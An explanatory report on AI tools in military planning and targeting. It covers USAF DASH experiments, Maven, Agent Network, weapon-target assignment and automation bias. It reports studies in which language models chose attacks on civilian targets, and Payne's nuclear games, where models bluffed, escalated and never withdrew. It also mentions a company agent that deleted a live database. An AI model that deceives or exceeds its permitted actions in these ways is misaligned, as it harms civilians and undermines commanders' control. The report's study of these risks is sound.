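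The marks also depend on another hidden choice, the range of the scale. Suppose the speed scale runs from 0 to 100 minutes, so that plan A gets 9 for taking ten minutes and plan B gets 5 for taking fifty. If a programmer extends the scale to 200 minutes, the same times earn 9.5 and 7.5. Under the first set of weights, plan A now scores 7.1 and plan B 7.7, so the software recommends plan B instead, although neither the plans nor the weights have changed.

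Adding up marks also lets a very good result on one criterion make up for a terrible result on another. Speed may be allowed to make up for high fuel use, but not for losing the bridge if that means failing the mission. Minimum levels of the kind Simon proposed prevent this. If a plan must score at least 6 for the bridge, the software rejects plan A whatever the weights are.

The criteria for ranking plans can leave out important considerations. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that scoring plans only by enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the errors of past wars of attrition. It argues for also testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits. In the river example, a plan that shells a village to protect the bridge would score well in the table above because the table has no column for harm to civilians.

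### Presenting the options

A single recommendation is easy to read but doesn't show how close the alternatives were. This is one reason Kase and colleagues want a short list of near-optimal plans. In the river example, the software would show plans A and B together, with their marks, and state what would have to be true for each to be the better choice.

The highest-scoring plans are often nearly identical. In a search through 276,480 combinations, the top three may differ only in one company's start time, by as little as ten minutes. A program can avoid this by picking the best plan, removing every plan that puts two or more companies in the same positions as that one, and picking the best of the rest. The second plan may score noticeably lower, but it gives the commander a real choice. COA-GPT's prompt calls for options that differ significantly and leaves that judgment to the language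 model. In the published test the prompt called for only one plan at a time, so the test doesn't show how much the options in a set would differ.

A ranked list with scores can lead the commander to start at the top and read the other plans as reasons to confirm the first. To reduce this risk, the software could show the plans side by side in random order, with scores for each criterion but no total, until the commander has said which one looks best and why. It could then show the totals as a check on that choice. Klein's work on recognition-primed decisions suggests that an experienced commander will often already have a plan in mind, and the software could include that plan in the comparison without marking whose it is.

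There is a good argument for letting machines draft courses of action. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, a 2024 opinion piece for the Belfer Center, serving officers Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey expect AI agents to consider more factors than a human staff, produce more objective plans and save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. They also hope agents will reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear. They give no test results, but Brender describes the same habit. A program has no career to risk by proposing a plan the commander dislikes, but its plans may still be biased towards the commander's idea if the commander's comments shape every draft.

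Staff officers also learn from drafting. The engineer who tries to fit a minefield into the plan discovers that it would block the brigade's own route, and the supply officer finds out which road can carry the ammunition trucks. When the bridge is damaged at 1100, those officers already know why they rejected the other crossing and can adapt quickly. A staff that has only approved a finished plan may have to work this out under fire. It also loses a chance to notice that the order is ambiguous when two officers' sketches conflict. Slides on AI for operational planning from QinetiQ, a British defence company, say planners need to develop a deep understanding of the environment they will operate in. One tool in the slides shows which passages of the source documents it used, so planners can at least read them.

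Checking a machine's plans takes some of the same expertise as writing them. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that software in US Air Force trials produced more options faster, but that people still had to check that each was viable. Officers who never draft plans will have less practice at spotting one that can't work. A headquarters could maintain this skill by having staff sketch one plan by hand before opening the software's list. In the river example, this might take half an hour and would give the staff their own plan to compare with plans A and B.

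## Are machine-made plans better than those of human staff?

The main public comparison comes from US Air Force experiments held in Las Vegas since 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In a typical experiment, six software companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks building tools for one small part of air command. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, then work through a simulated battle with and without the tools. The software is clearly faster, but it is much less certain that its plans are better, and nearly all the published figures come from the Air Force itself.

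### Speed and errors in DASH-2

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the series, said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per minute. The team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave much lower figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many. Claude may have been describing one tool and Ohlund an average, but neither explained the difference.

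Claude took eight seconds to generate the ten plans, but that doesn't include checking them. If an officer needs a minute and a half to check each one, the total is just over 15 minutes, about as long as the staff took to write three. The headquarters would still be better off, because it would have ten checked plans instead of three unchecked ones, but the advantage would be far less than 400-fold.

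Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude was more cautious and said some plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target's heat from the sensor. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

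These statements are compatible, because human planners make mistakes too. But software that makes errors at the human rate and produces 30 times as many options will produce 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 percent. That would reduce the number of invalid options per 300 from about 90 to fewer than 30. Most officers would look only at the top few, so the most useful figure would be how often the first-ranked option was valid, which the Air Force doesn't seem to have published.

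### Why the humans did badly in DASH-3

In DASH-3, two months later, 97 percent of the best AI tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human crews', according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The crews, who came from the United States, Canada and Britain, took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

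The 48 percent suggests that the crews were not doing their normal jobs, because an air force whose crews routinely produced unworkable plans half the time would be in serious trouble. Ohlund confirmed this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual performance data, because getting new software approved for classified networks might have taken months.

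A reasonable reply to this criticism is that wars produce unfamiliar problems, and these ones were new to the software too. Crews and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile performance, and the people forgot parts of it that the best software retained. DASH-3 is therefore decent evidence that software handles a long, new briefing better than stressed people do, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than a staff that knows its own weapons and has worked together for a year.

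The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Its developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages before the software used them, while the crews had to read the briefing as it came. A headquarters may not have developers available to prepare the data when new orders arrive.

The testing covered little weather, although weather was the problem in Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. A tool could score 97 percent without showing that it would change the weapon when clouds covered a target.

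The headline comparison also compares the best tool with typical human performance. Picking the winner after seeing the scores exaggerates how good it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce a valid plan 85 percent of the time, and judges mark 30 plans from each. The highest score will average about 93 percent through luck alone. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

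Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use. DASH-3 also tested only the generation of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give experienced crews problems from inside and outside their field and let them use their normal data. Each crew would plan some problems alone and others with the software, and half the crews would start with the software because crews improve with practice. In DASH-1, according to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then did a similar one with the prototypes, so any benefit from practice would have made the prototypes look better.

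The software should also plan the same problems by itself. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory who worked on the series, predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either alone. That is plausible, but the published DASH-3 results give rates for machine plans and human plans, with no separate rate for plans that crews made with the tools. If a crew rejects good suggestions or accepts bad ones, the team could do worse than the software alone.

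Developers should receive the documents when the crews do, and any time they spend preparing the data should count toward their tool's time. The results should include every tool and crew, with a separate figure for each tool's first choice.

The Air Force scored DASH-3 itself, and the team that ran it has the job of connecting such tools to the service's future command network. Scores from several outside judges who don't know whether a person or a program wrote each plan would be more convincing. Several are needed because experts disagree about planning. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified planners marked the same staff work item by item. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that low, the choice of judges could easily move a viability score by several points. Some of the plans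 should also be tested in a simulation against an opponent who reacts, since even a unanimous panel can be wrong.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which linked tools for deciding what can be done about a target, choosing the weapons, and adding the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could finish five or six in that time with the software. He had also had a week's practice by then. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that plan quality rose during the second week but gives no rate for valid plans. The operators themselves judged the tools, with the developers sitting directly behind them. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under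 way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

Linking tools also allows small errors to add up, as they do when a plan depends on several document searches. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued in 2025 for keeping AI tasks narrow at first. He explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check a narrow task because they have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Officers who see only the final output of three linked tools are less able to check it this way.

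A further DASH in July 2026 made one clear improvement by using software from the Air Force's laboratory to measure the crews' performance in real time, with and without the companies' tools. The scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the battle. But Henley's official September article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no accuracy or viability rates for this experiment either. The 97 and 48 percent figures from DASH-3 therefore remain the most detailed public comparison of quality.

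### What the plans leave out

A viability score measures whether a proposed plan would work, so a plan may score well even if it overlooks something important. MA-Bench tests for omissions, but at an earlier stage of planning, when the staff analyses the mission. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, gave 20 language models ten invented crises to analyse. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts had written 1,257 criteria, each a specific point that a good analysis should make or a mistake it should avoid, and another language model checked the answers against them.

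The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, answers included 58 percent of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner had to infer. The models were good at repeating limits on the operation but poor at working out what the commander would need to know next. About 60 percent of the missed points were simple omissions. At the river, such a model would probably report that the bridge must stay usable, but would be less likely to point out that somebody must decide by noon whether to prepare it for demolition.

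Answers also contained an average of three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating a moderate-confidence report as a confirmed fact. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a content filter that cut off every answer to one of the crises in mid-sentence, and four out of five answers to another. A headquarters that depended on this model would need another way to plan those operations.

MA-Bench has no answers written by people, so it is unclear whether a human staff would score above or below 62 percent. Scale AI is also the contractor for Thunderforge, and low scores for unaided models may help it sell larger systems built around those models. The company has released the documents, the grading checklists and every graded answer, so others can check the results.

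### Whether a workable plan is lawful

Suppose the software at the river proposes shelling a second bridge upstream to delay the enemy. The guns have the range and the ammunition, so the plan is workable. Whether it is lawful depends partly on what the enemy uses that bridge for and how many civilians are likely to be on it. It may also be unwise, because the brigade might need the bridge the next day.

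*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose targets. Newer models have since replaced all three. In each simulation, six copies of one model played the leaders of six unnamed countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, a leader could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, five kinds of attack on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge on a supply route. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

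| Model | Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | Dual-use targets attacked per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Attacking a purely civilian target breaks the legal principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to direct their attacks only at military objectives. Attacks on dual-use targets can be lawful, but someone has to assess each case. Drinkall also assigned every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three past attacks of the same kind, such as 5 for the bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average number of expected deaths per attack rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test could make a model look safer than it would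 be in a long crisis. Attacks on civilian targets varied little by region and more by model, though 30 simulations were too few to separate GPT-4o reliably from Gemini-2.5.

The first column gives the number of attacks, not the share of recommendations that were unlawful. Six leaders with three actions in each of 14 turns can make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 attacks were only about 1.4 percent of the possible total. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the listed actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. The list even included a refugee camp as a target, which a competent staff would never propose to a commander. Still, a model that takes such an option even occasionally needs close supervision. Drinkall has no human players for comparison, so the rates can't show whether officers would have chosen more lawfully.

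In a different test, *WARBENCH*, which has 136 scenarios, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0 percent for compliance with the law of war. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31.0 percent. That low score is a problem for the battalion at the river, which may have to rely on a similarly small model when the enemy jams its radio links. Across all models, 38 percent of violations involved disproportionate force and 27 percent involved attacks on protected sites. Models that refused military requests more often were not reliably more lawful when they did answer, so a buyer can't treat frequent refusals as a sign of legal judgement.

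### Escalation in simulated crises

A lawful plan can still start a larger war. Researchers first tested language models for this risk in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recounts that Rivera and colleagues found several of them prone to escalate in simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

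In his own study, Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking how extreme they were. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

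The models often bluffed. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, whereas GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a deadline. One model that had seemed passive became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at the deadline. However, each model played only 12 games against the others, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not be the only cause.

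These results are hard to apply to a battalion's planning software, because a battalion has no nuclear weapons and the software leaves the choice to an officer. The game also had no human players, so people might have escalated too under the same rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

Military plans contain many deadlines, and their effect is easier to test at a lower level. A staff could give its software the order to hold a crossing until 1800, then the same order with no end time, running each several times. If the plans with a deadline put civilians or the reserve company at far greater risk, the commander should know that before choosing one.

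## How does a decision become a weapon assignment?

After the commander approves a course of action, the headquarters decides which weapon to use against each target. US forces now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the government owns (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Public demonstrations of Maven follow a single target from discovery to strike. But a headquarters under attack usually has several targets and too few weapons, so it also has to solve an older mathematical problem, weapon-target assignment.

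### One target's path through Maven

CSIS describes the steps, drawing on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Suppose the battalion at the river has access to Maven, and a drone films a tank on the eastern road.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the tank in the video and draws a yellow box around it | Nothing |
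| Validation | Shows the label with the video and other sensor data | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Nomination | Copies the tank's type and position into a target record | Selects the tank as a target |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the weapons within reach, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares them and picks one |
| Approval | Shows the proposed strike | Approves or refuses it, if authorised to do so |
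| Order | Sends the order to the unit that will fire | Clicks to order the strike |
| Assessment | Shows video of the target after the strike | Judges whether the tank is out of action |

The published accounts give few details of nomination and approval, so those two rows partly reflect ordinary targeting practice.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* calls the ranking tool the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" and reports that it proposes both the weapon and the ammunition. Blue outlines on the screen mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The bridge would have a blue outline only if somebody had entered it as a no-strike zone. If the artillery could hit the tank in three minutes and a helicopter with guided missiles in fifteen, a ranking by time would put the artillery first. But if the tank is close to the bridge, the commander may prefer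 to wait for the helicopter.

The clicks in the right-hand column call for different kinds of knowledge. An officer who accepts the label "tank" has confirmed only what the object is. It might belong to the brigade, or be a wreck that no longer matters. Deciding whether to strike it requires knowing the plan, and choosing a weapon requires knowing what else the battalion may need that weapon for. Putting all of this on one screen saves time, but it also makes it easy to treat the later decisions as formalities. (Who may approve a strike depends on each force's rules.)

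Validation can be very quick. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That would have been reckless with Maven's first models, whose detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Even those models were sometimes useful, as when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a raid whom the human screeners had all missed. The models have improved, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a current error rate.

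Some intelligence may also reach commanders before anyone has checked it. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no people involved in preparing or distributing it. A headquarters that receives such a report has to check it, or at least know that nobody else has checked it.

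### Data, users and language models

Maven's data include satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and written reports. Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January, as Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran.

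Many Maven users have no part in choosing targets. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's newer uses. The Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through Maven, and about 5,500 of its people used the system in the month before an August training summit. An agreement of 1 October allows every Marine command to have accounts, whereas the previous licence covered selected units on one secret network. The Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven, according to Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

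In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he expected this by the end of September. No public announcement seems to confirm that the Pentagon met that date. Feinberg also assigned oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office and responsibility for future contracts to the Army. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. For the 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

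Language models in Maven work mainly with text and the record of past detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. At the river, an officer might ask which enemy vehicles have moved north since midnight. Palantir's documents also describe tools for asking questions about uploaded files, building custom assistants and checking which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

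Anthropic's Claude initially supplied these language functions because it was the first leading model available on classified networks. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

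The change followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California struck down one designation on 27 August 2026, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld another, under a law that defines such risks more broadly, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request as of 20 November.

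Replacing one model with another calls for new tests, even if the change may be technically easy. Models differed greatly in how they treated civilian targets in both Drinkall's simulations and *WARBENCH*. Sankar says that the people who build applications choose the model, so two officers could get different answers to the same question about the eastern road because their tools run on different models.

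### Sharing weapons among several targets

Suppose two enemy missiles are now approaching the river, one aimed at the bridge and the other at a supply depot. An air-defence unit has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of stopping the missile it is fired at. The staff has given the bridge a value of 10 and the depot 6. For simplicity, assume that any missile that gets through destroys its target.

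Weapon-target assignment looks for the allocation with the lowest expected loss. For each incoming missile, the program multiplies the value of what the missile would hit by the missile's chance of surviving every interceptor assigned to it. It then adds up the results. In symbols, the program minimises

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value attached to target i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j stops it. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j goes to target i and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon can go to only one target. A missile survives one interceptor with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With three identical interceptors, there are four ways to use them all:

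| Interceptors for bridge and depot | Expected loss at bridge | Expected loss at depot | Total | Total if the depot is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 6.27 | 20.27 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 6.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 3.54 | 4.80 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 | 10.54 |

The best allocation is two interceptors for the bridge and one for the depot, with an expected loss of 2.7. If the brigade then reports that the depot holds its only reserve of artillery ammunition, and the staff raises the depot's value to 20, the bridge's second interceptor should go to the depot instead, even though the missiles and interceptors are the same.

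The commander's intent enters the calculation through these values, so someone has to turn an instruction such as "Keep the bridge usable" into a number. If the bridge no longer matters once the brigade has crossed, but its value in the table is still 10, the program will keep assigning interceptors to defend it. The program treats a village missing from the table as worth nothing, so it will never assign an interceptor to defend it.

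If the bridge is valued at 10, the same allocation is best for any depot value between 0.9 and 10, so a rough comparison of values is usually enough here, as it is with the weights for ranking plans. When the weapons differ from each other, the ratio between the values can matter as well as their order.

Having different types of weapon also makes the problem harder to solve. With identical interceptors, the program can assign them one at a time, each where it reduces the expected loss most. The first goes to the bridge and saves 7, the second to the depot and saves 4.2, and the third to the bridge and saves another 2.1. Suppose instead that only two interceptors are left, and they differ. A long-range one has a 0.9 chance of stopping the missile aimed at the bridge and a 0.8 chance of stopping the one aimed at the depot. A short-range one beside the bridge has chances of 0.8 and 0.1. The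 one-at-a-time method would use the long-range interceptor for the bridge, because that is the biggest single saving. The short-range one could then do almost nothing for the depot, and the expected loss would be at least 6.2. Using the long-range interceptor for the depot and the short-range one for the bridge cuts the expected loss to 3.2.

Officers who use Maven may be assigning weapons one target at a time. The public demonstrations show a ranking of weapons for one selected target. An officer who takes the top weapon for each target in turn may use up the only weapon that could have reached a later target. The recommender may consider all the targets together, but the public accounts don't explain its method.

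As with courses of action, there are soon too many combinations to check. Twenty different weapons can be allocated to twenty targets in 20²⁰ ways, a number with 27 digits. No known method always finds the best allocation quickly for large cases of the general problem, so practical programs often look for a good allocation that they can find in time, which is sensible when a missile will land in ninety seconds.

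The probabilities need checking as much as the values do. If jamming reduces each interceptor's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5, the best allocation is still two for the bridge and one for the depot, but the expected loss doubles to 5.5. The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If the enemy has found a way to defeat this type of interceptor, the second will probably fail for the same reason as the first, so firing two at the same missile gains very little.

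More time can reduce losses more than a better calculation can. If the missiles are far enough away, the unit can fire one interceptor at each, check the results, and then fire the third at a missile that is still flying. This reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8. Faster software can therefore help by leaving time for a second shot, even when it recommends the same first shots an officer would have chosen.

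### What the productivity figures measure

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS considers this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect.

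The saving is probably real, since much of the older work was moving data between systems by hand. But the 100 to 1 ratio is too neat, because the first figure counts the people in the cell, while the second may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. Maven also depends on people outside the room, such as those who label training images and keep the data feeds running. In an exercise, unlike a war, the organisers decide what there is to find. The assessment CSIS quotes also doesn't specify whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time per target or the share of targets that were correct.

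Whitworth also gave a figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which took it from The Register. This is the rate of output, and somebody still has to review the recommendations. The two figures come from different settings, but combining them gives a rough idea of the time available for review. Twenty reviewers working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations, assuming no breaks and one reviewer per recommendation. If two people have to check each one, each has 36 seconds.

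An officer can compare a video image with a label in 72 seconds, but can't find out in that time whether people still live in a building. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 120 recommendations an hour, and keeping up with 1,000 would take 167 people. A headquarters can limit the software to what its staff can review, but the staff's pace then determines the real output. In practice, far fewer than 1,000 targets an hour seem to get through. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, on its record day supporting Ukraine, passed on 267 potential targets with Maven's help, which the software would produce in 16 minutes at 1,000 an hour.

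Sankar himself made a more extreme comparison, saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour shifts and ten working days, the old method took four hours of work per strike, and the new one takes about 14 seconds. That is too little time for anyone to examine a target, so the claim makes more sense if the one person is matching aircraft and weapons to targets that other people have already checked. In that case, the four hours don't include the time those people spent.

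Manson also quotes an unnamed official at the geospatial agency who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Even if both figures are right, they apply only to the steps that the software performs. Suppose a strike at the river takes an hour: 40 minutes to find the target and choose a weapon, and 20 for approval, loading and flight. Making the first part 50 times faster cuts it to 48 seconds, but the whole strike still takes almost 21 minutes, which is just under three times as fast as before. Speeding it up much further would mean shortening the approval.

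### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026 as a faster way to turn intelligence into options. In Maven's public demonstrations, a person selects a detection and asks what could strike it. Agent Network's software agents start earlier, without being asked. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for important developments and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

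According to the same announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this rules out a strike that no person has chosen, but it leaves open how much the agents narrow the choice beforehand. If they find 40 vehicles near the river and offer options against only five, the other 35 may include the column circling to the north. Officials could make the assurance more meaningful by explaining what the agents discard and whether a commander can look at it.

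Outside specialists disagree about how far to trust agents with such work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that today's language models can't reliably solve tasks that need more computation than the models can perform, however confident their answers sound. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Weapon-target assignment with many different weapons is a good example of a task that needs more. An agent can avoid much of Sikka's objection by passing the values and probabilities to an ordinary optimisation program and reporting the result. The agent could still enter a wrong value, which the program couldn't detect.

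Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication about agents, is more optimistic about what agents can do. He told Defense One that he had seen them do weeks of analysis in an afternoon. But he worries about control, and mentions a company whose agent deleted a database that was in use. He wants agents to have firm limits, a log of their actions and a person responsible for the result. For the tank on the eastern road, the log could show which sources the agent searched, when each image was taken and which other targets it rejected.

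Keeping such records may become difficult as agents multiply. A defence official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network. But Tom's Hardware cites a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, which found that Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

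## Do officers rely too much on the machine's advice?

Leaving every decision to a commander is a safeguard only if the commander uses the machine's advice well. A commander can err by following advice that other evidence shows is wrong (automation bias) or by rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Debate about military AI mostly concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The fatal errors of the Patriot air-defence missile in 2003 are a standard example. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that aversion, or trusting the machine too little, can do just as much harm. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

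Automation bias can lead an officer to make errors of commission, such as shelling a farm lorry because the software labels it a tank, and errors of omission, such as never looking at the northern approach because the software has raised no alert there. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues write that people may rely too heavily on a machine because it saves mental effort and because it lets them share the blame if things go wrong, which the researchers call moral buffering.

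### Counting the errors

Suppose the software at the river gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each of 100 vehicles belongs to the enemy, and 90 of its answers are correct. An officer reviews every answer, rejects 18 of the correct ones and accepts 5 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (90 cases) | 72 correct decisions | 18 errors |
| Software wrong (10 cases) | 5 errors | 5 correct decisions |

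Together, the officer and the software are right 77 times out of 100, while the software alone is right 90 times. It is less clear whether this officer trusts the software too much or too little. The officer accepts half of the software's wrong answers and rejects only a fifth of its right ones, which looks like automation bias. But 18 of the 23 errors come from rejecting right answers, because a good system gives far more right answers than wrong ones.

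The same habits would help with a less accurate system. If the software were right only 60 times in 100, the officer would accept 48 of the right answers and reject 20 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions. At these rates of acceptance, the officer's review improves the result when the software's accuracy is below about 71 percent and harms it above that.

One kind of error may also be worse than the other. If all 100 answers were "enemy" and the battalion fired at every vehicle the officer confirmed, the officer's review would spare five civilian vehicles and let 18 enemy ones escape. The review is worthwhile if hitting a civilian vehicle is more than 3.6 times as bad as missing an enemy one, and many commanders would accept that trade.

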